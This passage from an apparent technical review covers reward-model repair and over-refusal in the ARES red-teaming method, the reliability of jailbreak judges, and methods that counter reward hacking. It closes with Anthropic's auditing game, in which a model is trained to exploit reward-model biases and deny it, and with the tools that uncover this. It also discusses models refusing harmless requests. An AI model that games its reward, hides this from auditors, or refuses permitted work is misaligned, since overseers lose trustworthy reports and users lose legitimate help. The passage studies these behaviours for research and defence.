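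The strict cutoff is also a reason not to compare these rates with those of other studies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier measurement research that found the conditions for comparing attack success rates across systems are rarely met.

### The reward model on RewardBench

RewardBench's pairs come from outside ARES, so they test whether the reward model's repair extends beyond the Mentor's attacks. The table gives the share of pairs that Liang and colleagues found it ranked correctly:

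| Part of RewardBench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, dangerous requests | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusals, offensive requests | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| DoNotAnswer | 78.7 | 94.8 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, should respond | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| Chat | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Hard chat | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Reasoning | 98.3 | 98.2 |

Most of the improvement is on DoNotAnswer, a set of 136 requests that a model should decline. The reward model preferred the wrong response on 29 of them before the repair and on about 7 afterwards. This is good evidence that it learned something general. It is also the best evidence that the original reward model tended to favor harmful answers, since Liang and colleagues do not report how many joint failures their search found.

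Only the safety score for harmless requests that a model should answer fell. Errors rose from 12 to about 16 out of 250. This could be chance, but an increase is what one would expect from a reward model trained on many examples of preferred refusals.

The published safety average rises from 93.2 to 97.6, which slightly overstates the gain because the two figures seem to be averaged differently. The first matches an average over all prompts, while the second matches an unweighted average of the five safety scores. Averaging over prompts both times gives a rise from 93.2 to about 96.8.

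### How much the reward-model repair adds

Among the policy results, the closest test of this is a comparison of attack data. Liang and colleagues collected 3,000 successful prompts with each of FLIRT, APRT, Ferret and ARES. They then trained the policy on each set using the original reward model, so only the policy was repaired.

| | FLIRT | APRT | Ferret | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
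| HarmBench, safe | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| XSTest, wrong refusals | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Hours to collect the prompts | 12 | 28 | 8.5 | 6.75 |

ARES's prompts gave the safest policy and the fewest wrong refusals, in the shortest time. But the comparison is not quite even, because Liang and colleagues rebuilt the other three methods with the standard Qwen3-8B as the attacker, while ARES used the version with its refusals removed. The standard model may refuse to write some attacks or write weaker ones, which could explain part of the difference in both time and quality.

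Policy-only repair with 3,000 ARES prompts reached 0.86 on HarmBench. Full repair reached 0.91 with 2,000 samples and 0.95 with 4,000. More data cannot explain the improvement from 0.86 to 0.91, because full repair used fewer samples. If the test used all 400 HarmBench prompts, policy-only repair left about 56 unsafe answers and full repair with 2,000 samples left about 36, a larger difference than chance variation in the choice of prompts would normally produce. This is fairly good indirect evidence that repairing the reward model helps, although each figure seems to come from a single training run.

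But the original reward model was good enough for much of the improvement. Policy-only repair accounts for 15 of the 18 points that ARES gained over initial RLHF on StrongReject and 11 of the 20 on HarmBench. Joint failures still need a repaired reward model, but the original model could evidently help remove most of the harmful answers on these benchmarks.

The quality of the attack data matters about as much as the extra stage of repairing the reward model. Repairing both the reward model and the policy with uniformly sampled failures reached 0.91 on StrongReject and 0.88 on HarmBench, while repairing only the policy with adaptively chosen failures reached 0.94 and 0.86.

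A direct test would train the policy twice on the same 4,000 failures, once with each reward model. Liang and colleagues did not report one, though the extra policy run would take only about an hour and a half. They also did not test repairing the policy first, but that would produce the same policy as policy-only repair, because repairing the reward model after the policy has finished training cannot change the policy.

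Repairing only the reward model would also leave the policy unchanged, so its effect would have to be measured another way. Best-of-n sampling from the unrepaired policy would show whether choosing answers by the new scores gives safer ones. Training the policy on ordinary prompts with the repaired reward model would show whether repairing the policy requires the attack prompts. The ARES paper also doesn't compare its method with Adv-RM's method of repairing a reward model, so we don't know whether ARES's pairs repair a reward model better than other adversarial pairs.

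### A second search of the repaired system

The repair removed most of the failures this search can find. When Liang and colleagues ran the search again on the repaired system, the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. At that rate, the maximum of 15,000 attempts would yield about 645 failures, and collecting another 4,000 would take about 93,000 attempts.

They go further and say the fall proves the repair eliminated the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities. The second search cannot support that, because it uses the same taxonomy of topics, personas, goals and tactics that produced the training data. Any harmful subject missing from the taxonomy was missing from both the training data and the second search. The adaptive weights also help less against a stronger policy, since they change only after a success.

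The RedTeam row in the main results probably has the same limitation. Liang and colleagues leave this set out of their overview of benchmarks, and it appears to consist of ARES's own attacks. ARES beat the PKU data by 29 points on RedTeam, but by only 3 on StrongReject and 7 on HarmBench. The results on the two outside benchmarks are therefore much better estimates of ARES's advantage.

They are still fixed sets, and a fixed attack set can make a defence look stronger than it is, because resisting those prompts does not imply resisting others. The concern is greater because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models trained the same way fail on different attacks. Attacking the repaired policy with FLIRT, APRT and Ferret would have been a stronger test, and Liang and colleagues already had all three running.

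### The judge behind the safety rates

Liang and colleagues emphasise that they use their judge only in the search and train the policy against the repaired reward model. This keeps the policy from learning directly to raise the judge's scores. But they use the same judge to determine what goes into the repair and to calculate the safety rates that measure whether it worked. Any harmful answers the judge misses during the search will probably also count as safe in the final results.

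To check the judge, three security researchers labelled 100 answers from the search as safe or unsafe under the judge's own policy rubric. They agreed with every score of 0 and with 96% of the higher scores. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the safe labels and 97% of the unsafe ones.

The safety rates depend most on the agreement on scores of 0, but the sample can't have contained many of them because the unrepaired policy answered most attacks harmfully. With 30 such scores, finding no errors would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%, twice the share of unsafe answers that ARES reports on HarmBench after the repair. The sample also came from the unrepaired policy, whose answers may be easier to classify than those of a policy trained to avoid the obvious failures.

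*REPRO* (2026), which presents another automated red-teaming search, describes a related limit. Rechecking a sample with other judges can reveal false alarms, but it cannot bound the errors of a search guided by the original judge.

Evaluators can also agree on most answers but disagree on most of the harmful ones. In their comparison of eight evaluators, Wan and colleagues had a person label the 1,040 answers to one kind of attack. The evaluators were unanimous on 928 of the answers (89%), but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the person considered harmful. A repaired policy is hard to evaluate for the same reason, since most of its answers are plain refusals and the result depends on the few harmful ones.

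Other recent studies found high rates of both false alarms and missed harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 |
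| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.89 | 0.06 |

If a policy answered 20% of attacks harmfully, a judge with a recall of 0.17 would catch only about 3.5 of those 20 percentage points, and the policy would look about 96% safe. These numbers do not transfer directly to ARES, whose judge is also a prompted Qwen model but has a much longer rubric and counts anything short of a full refusal as unsafe. Gao used one short, untuned prompt, which may explain some of the low recall. The spread between judges is still a good reason to measure a judge's recall before trusting a safety rate.

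The style of an answer can also affect whether a safety classifier recognizes it as harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles. Human labels hardly changed, but the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers when they read like stories, up from 12% before the rewriting. ShieldGemma, which ARES uses to filter prompts, missed half of the harmful answers even in their original style. Judging answers is a different task from filtering prompts, but this result adds to the concern that the filter discarded useful attacks.

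In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) study false alarms. They collected 6,642 human labels for answers to five kinds of attack on four models. On a balanced subset, four established judges did little better than chance. The result sounds worse than it is, because the study included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals, as well as any harmful answers that the first judge missed. The human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also found mainly false alarms, with many refusals labelled as compliance.

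False alarms would make ARES's discovery rate too high and its safety rates too low, so they do not undermine its main claim. But Schwinn and colleagues also found that, for several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. This weakens the validation, because it makes DeepSeek's agreement with the Qwen judge less reliable evidence than the human labels.

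ARES's strict cutoff gives it some protection against disagreement between judges. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judges from different model families to classify answers from 21 open models. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. They disagreed most about answers that combine a disclaimer with some help. ARES counts any such answer as unsafe, so its judge mostly has to recognise refusals. This makes the safety rate more reliable, but also makes it closer to a measure of refusal than of harm.

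### Safety and over-refusal

A policy that refused everything would score 1.00 on all four safety benchmarks, so those scores mean little without a test of harmless requests. ARES uses XSTest for this and does well, with wrong refusals rising only from 7% to 10%, or about eight more of the 250 harmless prompts.

XSTest is a fairly easy test, however. Zhang and colleagues found that the same models refused, on average, 12% of XSTest's prompts and 40% of FalseReject's. The FalseReject figure is high partly because the dataset kept only prompts that some model had refused. Even so, a policy can do well on XSTest and still refuse many harder harmless requests.

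When testing for over-refusal, the kind of prompt matters more than its difficulty. ARES trains the policy to refuse requests with a professional persona and a respectable purpose. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with role-play, hypothetical framings or personas. An 8-billion-parameter model in that study refused 17.5% of such prompts. A real forensics expert preparing a courtroom demonstration might write a prompt very similar to one of the Mentor's attacks. XSTest's short questions, such as how to kill a Python process, can't show whether the repaired policy would still help that expert.

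Liang and colleagues expect that removing the last 4.3% of failures would make the policy much more cautious. They describe these failures as complex or ambiguous cases where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. They did not try a second repair, but their ablation shows the trade-off. The policy trained without FalseReject was both the safest on StrongReject and the most likely to refuse harmless prompts.

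Other training experiments had similar results. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) varied how closely its harmless training examples resembled the cues that lead a model to refuse. As the resemblance decreased, attacks succeeded less often but the model refused more harmless prompts. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion also raised false refusals. Adding harmless prompts close to the boundary made the refusals more precise, though the model then missed slightly more harmful requests.

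The trade-off is much weaker between models than within one training recipe. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.2% of toxic ones, while the Indian model Airavata did badly on both, at 41% and 12%. In the attack comparison above, ARES's prompts also produced both the safest policy and the fewest wrong refusals. Better data can improve both, so keeping the policy helpful does not necessarily require accepting the remaining 4.3%.

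ARES could produce such data. For each attack, the Mentor could write a harmless request with the same persona, goal and tactic, along with a helpful answer and a needless refusal. The first stage would then teach the reward model to prefer the helpful answer, and the second would train the policy to distinguish the attack from the harmless request. Holding some of these requests out of training would provide the test that XSTest does not.

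## Repairing the reward while the policy trains

ARES repairs its reward model once and then keeps it fixed while the policy trains. The repair data contain answers from the unrepaired policy and the Mentor, but as the policy trains, it starts to write answers unlike any of them. The reward model then has to extrapolate again, and the policy can find new errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that optimisation almost always raises the reward model's own score, so the score doesn't reveal these errors. A repair that continues during training therefore needs information from outside the reward model.

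In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a one-off repair. They trained a policy to answer patients as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences, and recorded the tricks that raised the policy's score. They then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 preference pairs plus about 15,000 new ones whose rejected responses used these tricks, and trained a new policy against it. As with the first policy, quality rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

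The two published lists of tricks overlap considerably, although Baldo and colleagues describe the second set as mostly different from the first. At least six of the 15 entries in the second list closely resemble earlier ones, such as asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words at length. The retraining seems to have left some old errors in place as well as missing new ones.

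### New preferences in every round

Iterated RLHF deals with this by repeatedly collecting preferences on the current policy's outputs, retraining the reward model, and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger model supplied the gold reward in place of human raters. That model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

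In each round, Wolf and colleagues sampled two responses from the latest policy for each of 1,000 instructions and used the gold model to label the better one. They trained a new reward model on these labels, always starting from the same base model, and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They varied how they combined the data from different rounds, how they combined the reward models, and which policy each round started from.

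After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances, however the team combined the data. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage must come from having more data, since the last reward model learned from 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000. The version that kept only the newest 1,000 pairs is better evidence that fresh data helps, because its reward model had no more data than in the first round, but the policy no longer collapsed.

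The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the first round here probably had an unusually weak reward model to improve on. Going by Gao and colleagues' results, 1,000 comparisons are too few to train a good one.

The SFT model was the most reliable starting policy for each round. Restarting from it discards earlier training, but also any reward exploits the policy has learned. Policies that carried on from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few distinct responses for reinforcement learning to select from. Starting partway between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

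Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, did little better than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score was, by the fourth round, almost as good as pooling the data.

Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Nothing guarantees that further rounds would remove it. The process would settle if retraining on the new policy's outputs produced the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that this will happen when small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, but Wolf and colleagues note that PPO does not generally satisfy this condition.

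Even with these small models, each run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU. With human raters, the new labels would probably cost more than the computing. The labels correct the reward by adding outside information, but they bring the reward model closer to all of the raters' preferences, including the bad ones. If ChatGPT's users reward flattery, more rounds of their feedback will not stop the model from flattering them.

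### Cooper: corrections from an answer checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step and needs no human labels. It is designed for mathematics problems with known answers. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and scores a solution by comparing it with the reference answer. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. VerifyRM then trains on one new preference pair per problem.

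The preferred solution in each pair is one that Math-Verify has accepted. This program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. On a benchmark, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were right (96%), so its acceptances are reliable enough to train on. However, it rejected 204 of the 549 right solutions, because it often can't parse an answer in an unexpected format.

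To make the rejected solution, a language model rewrites the accepted one so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify has to reject the result. Math-Verify's rejections are less reliable, and only 72% of them were right on the same benchmark. The error rate here should be much lower, because each rewrite starts from a solution in a format that Math-Verify could read.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

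| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages are calculated from the five separate scores. The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, which does not match those scores and makes the collapse look milder than it was.

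The training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 with the fixed reward model, while the policy's accuracy fell, but the reward stayed near 0.5 with Cooper. VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy was 89.4% before training and remained around 89.7% throughout Cooper's updates, so a developer could not have used benchmark accuracy to tell the exploitable version from the safer one.

Cooper scores only half a point higher than Math-Verify alone. The experiment is good evidence that updating a reward model can prevent collapse, but weak evidence that a developer with a working checker needs a reward model. Cooper would be more useful where a checker recognises only some of the correct answers.

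The pairs also leave out the most obvious examples, the policy's own wrong solutions that VerifyRM overrates. Using them would mean trusting Math-Verify whenever it rejects a solution, whatever the format. If Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 solutions to a problem, Cooper has no pair and skips the update for that problem. The reward model therefore gets no direct correction on problems the policy cannot solve, where the policy can earn a high reward only by exploiting the reward model.

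Cooper's outside information is the reference answers and the program's rules. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to tasks with clear criteria for correctness. No program can establish that a counsellor's reply or a short story is good by comparing it with a reference answer.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues designed their method, Dynalize, for such open-ended tasks. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five training steps, a discovery step runs in the background:

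1. A large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores and the current list of penalties. A label shows whether each response scored above or below the average for its prompt, and so whether training is reinforcing it.
2. The model looks for flaws in the reinforced responses and describes each flaw so that a judge could recognise it in a single response. A flaw must appear under at least two prompts.
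3. A second call discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers.
4. At most one new penalty joins the list, and penalties that none of the sampled responses trigger drop out.

A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response against the whole list. The policy then receives

R(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.4 to a reply that opens with filler and asks three questions at once, and 1.0 to a plainer reply. Training favours the first reply by 0.4 until both habits are on the list. Each habit then subtracts 0.5, so the first reply gets 1.4 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.4, and training favours the plainer one by 0.6.

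Some habits become visible only when many responses are read together. When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story in a creative-writing run came to contain the word "galactic". As with ChatGPT's goblins, a single instance is harmless. Habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that contained the name of the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

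Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps on each task and measured quality with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for writing (0 to 100):

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

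The penalties raised the best score and prevented most of the later decline. They also helped when the policy trained on conversations with up to four of its own replies, where training with the reward model alone again led to a decline. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could favour the method. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found final-stage advantages of 0.46 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2, so any bias in that model's judging does not alone explain the gain. Baldo and colleagues report no similar check for writing.

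The outside information is GLM 5.2's judgement of what makes a response bad, which can be wrong. For example, one penalty applies when a counsellor introduces an observation with words such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which some clinicians might consider good practice. The counselling list also contains five versions of a penalty for explaining too much. If all five were active at once, one unwanted explanation could lower the reward by 2.5 points, when the average reward-model score late in training was only about 1. An expert could easily review every penalty from a run, since there are only 20 for counselling and 15 for writing.

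The judge accounts for most of the added computation. It checks 512 responses per step, or about 102,000 over a run, and has as many parameters as the policy. GLM 5.2 looks for new penalties only about 40 times. Baldo and colleagues don't report computing hours, but argue that the method takes less computation than retraining the reward model and restarting the policy's training.

The method is likely to miss rare faults. If a trick appears in 10% of responses, independently of the prompt, a sample has an 84% chance of containing it under at least two prompts. At 1%, the chance is 4%. The method therefore suits widespread tricks but is a poor safeguard against a serious harm that appears on only a few prompts.

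### Finding when exploitation began

A developer who knows when exploitation began can return to an earlier checkpoint. This is useful because Wolf and colleagues found that a badly overoptimised policy is hard to rescue. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to define and detect the start of exploitation. In its experiments, the reward is a judge's score against a written list of criteria (a rubric), plus a deliberate bonus of 0.5 for a particular shortcut.

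The paper defines the start of exploitation as the first step where two measures both pass their thresholds. The first measure is the average gap between the full reward and the score without the bonus. Because the bonus is all or nothing, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of responses earn it. The second is the share of top-scoring responses that use the shortcut. The researchers smooth both measures over five steps, try 12 combinations of thresholds and take the most common result.

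Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, generally earlier when the shortcut was more strongly associated with good answers. On health questions, a polite closing was about as likely in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 1.02), and exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise was less likely in successful answers (odds ratio 0.57), and exploitation began at step 460. This fits Shapira and colleagues' result that training amplifies whatever is correlated with reward.

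In ordinary training, nobody has a score with the bias removed. The paper therefore also tests an agent that reads only the training logs, which contain the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at different steps and narrows down when it took hold. Over six runs, the best version's estimates were off from the reference point by 20 steps on average, at a cost of about five cents per run. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each checkpoint separately found no exploitation in three of the six runs.

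All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent can also find the right time but name the wrong cause. In one run, the bonus went to a stock closing phrase. The agent cited the phrase as evidence but labelled the exploit length inflation, and a length penalty based on that label could have left the phrase in place. The logs show that behaviour changed and that the score rewarded the change, but someone still has to decide whether the change is bad.

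### Inferring the reward from the finished policy

Sometimes a developer has a policy that already exploits its reward, but not the reward model or the logs. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer what training rewarded by comparing the policy's responses before and after RLHF. Their method reverses the exact solution from the first section:

R(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

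If training made a response ten times as likely, its reward must be 2.3β higher than that of a response whose probability stayed the same. In practice, IR³ needs only samples from the original and trained policies. It trains a network to pick out one response from the trained policy placed among four from the original, and uses the network's score as the inferred reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the inferred rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the original RLHF policies, so they were almost as good by the judge's standard.

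A faithful copy of the reward includes its errors, so IR³ has to separate them from the legitimate parts. It splits the inferred reward into separate contributions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features with only a few active at once. Beigi and colleagues then give the method labelled examples of exploitation. It flags any feature that adds to the reward on these examples and whose contribution there is over two standard deviations above its average. For a policy that was too cautious, the flagged features included refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases.

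The repair trains the policy further on the inferred reward, now with a penalty for the flagged features. In the cautious policy, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This reinforcement learning takes about 20 to 50 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter policy. An alternative samples 16 responses per prompt, keeps the one with the best corrected score and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it. It takes only 5 to 10 GPU-hours and reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11.5%.

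The outside information is the set of about 100 to 500 labelled examples. As Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, someone must already know what the exploitation looks like. The log-reading agent or the penalty writer could suggest candidates for people to label.

IR³ also depends on a difference between the policy before and after RLHF. If the policy gives some kind of harmful answer equally often before and after training, the comparison does not reveal the problem. IR³ can therefore diagnose drift, but it would miss many of the joint failures that ARES looks for.

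## A model trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide it

A policy can exploit its reward model and deny doing so. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku model to do both, then challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. In this exercise, which they called an auditing game, the organisers know the answer and can check whether an audit finds it.

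### From invented biases to a general aim

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the three stages of training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and to responses that write numbers with at least one decimal place. They supposedly give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. Anthropic invented these biases, and the documents attribute them to a fictional Oxford study.

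The second stage trained the model to exploit most of the biases, using examples and then reinforcement learning. The third trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing. This fits one of the invented biases, that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. Under that bias, a model that aims for high scores should also deny that aim.

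Five of the biases appeared in the documents but not in the second stage, so the model was never rewarded for exploiting them. Learning only a list of habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not change how often it exploits these five. If it exploits them more after the second stage, it has learned more generally to do whatever it predicts reward models will score highly.

### Four teams and an AI investigator

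*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that not every team succeeded, even with tens of researcher-hours.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single run found the objective 13% of the time, and that runs often failed because the agent fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. The inspection tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to finding the objective. Searching the data helps a lot in this task because the documents describe the biases openly. These rates may be somewhat optimistic because Anthropic also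 used this task while developing the agent.

### The replica on Llama 3.3 70B

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data, so that others could test auditing methods on it. They used Anthropic's documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO on preference pairs.

For each prompt, the model wrote four answers under instructions to maximise its reward-model score and two without those instructions. A classifier counted the biases that each answer exploited, and the team used this count as the reward. A recipe with needless chocolate and a needless decimal place would get 2, and a plain recipe would get 0. The two answers with the highest rewards became the preferred responses, and the two with the lowest became the rejected ones. The team rewarded the model for exploiting 46 biases and held out five. One other bias was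 in neither group, probably the bias against admissions, which the last stage covers.

DPO made the model exploit both the rewarded and the held-out biases more often, and the concealment training did not undo this. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the high-scoring answers also increased exploitation of the rewarded biases, but it made the model exploit the held-out ones less often than before this stage. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect this decrease occurred because their data filter missed some answers where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach the model not to exploit the bias, while DPO learns only from the difference between two answers.

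A harder test used biases that the model had not read about in training. The model received several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and then a question about a different article. A model that aims to satisfy reward models' preferences should use more bullet points when the article attributes the preference to a reward model than when it names a mathematician. For Anthropic's original model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. For the replica, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The replica clearly generalises to biases it has read about in training, but the evidence that it would pursue any new one is weak.

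### What the model admits

To test the concealment, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude plan conversations that might draw out a confession and adapt them over three turns. In some versions, Claude could also write the opening words of the model's answer or knew the biases in advance. Before the concealment training, these conversations regularly got the model to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards, the confession rate was close to zero in every version.

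This is limited evidence by itself, because the concealment training used attacks from the same search. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried two others. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The other has it continue a plain text that mentions an assistant behaving strangely and stops where the cause should follow. Anthropic's original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second, while the replica revealed almost nothing with either.

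With 100 samples per method, only the second result shows a real difference between the models. If the replica's true rate with the first method were also 1.2%, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding no revelations in 100 samples.

Asking the model directly doesn't help either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the replica answered "no" when asked whether it had been trained to exploit specific reward-model biases. Confessions can also be false. Llama 3.3 70B without this training falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming on tests.

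### Methods that got past the denials

Some methods change the model so that it reports on itself more honestly. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, added a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers and then switch on to review the answer. They tested this reviewer on an equal mixture of answers that exploited a bias and answers that did not:

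| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The replica itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The replica with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The middle row matters most for prompt search. A capable model told to look for misbehaviour in the answers still missed more than half of the exploitation. Some of the gap between the last two rows may come from practice at reviewing, which ordinary Llama did not get. But the trained reviewer often named the invented bias behind an answer, and sometimes the fictional Oxford study, so it was using what the replica had learned. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and report results for the best of two to four review instructions, which makes the figures slightly favourable.

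*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single adapter, a set of extra weights, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to make each model describe its own. With the adapter, the replica's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it. None of the answers mentioned an aim to maximise reward-model scores, so an auditor would still have had to work out what the 16 biases had in common. The adapter also tends to produce reports of behaviours a model doesn't have, especially when the model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report.

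Two other methods do not rely on the model confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that also fired on the synthetic documents and where the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. This suggests that these habits share a mechanism, but the researchers already knew the biases when they recognised the pattern. In ordinary Llama the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, and the researchers say they do not know whether it would have helped an auditing team.

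Diff Mining compares the replica with ordinary Llama on unrelated text:

1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web texts and give every possible next token a logit, the raw score behind its probability.
2. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits the extra training raised most.
3. It counts how often each token appears in these lists and reports the most frequent ones.

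Suppose the training raised the logit of "chocolate" by 3 in a sentence about the weather. If the token's probability was one in a million, it is now about 20 in a million. Nobody would notice this in sampled text, but it is clear in the logits.

The reported tokens included "chocolate", "decimal", "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues matched them to at least a third of the 52 biases. The top four tokens were variants of "AI", which points to the common theme. Colour words also appeared with Spanish and multilingual texts, matching a held-out bias about answers in Spanish.

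These results would give an auditor a good start, but Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of biases they already had. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "Kotlin" would have to guess what the model does with them. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the training. Some of the signal probably comes from the documents, which discuss AI and each bias at length. Ordinary RLHF includes no such documents, so the signal there could be weaker.

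### AuditBench: many hidden behaviours

Testing on one model is not enough to tell which auditing methods work in general. AuditBench has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and presenting code that only fits the test cases as a complete solution. The aim of exploiting reward-model biases is not one of the 14. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents and half from example conversations, and all were trained not to confess to it.

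An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times per set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
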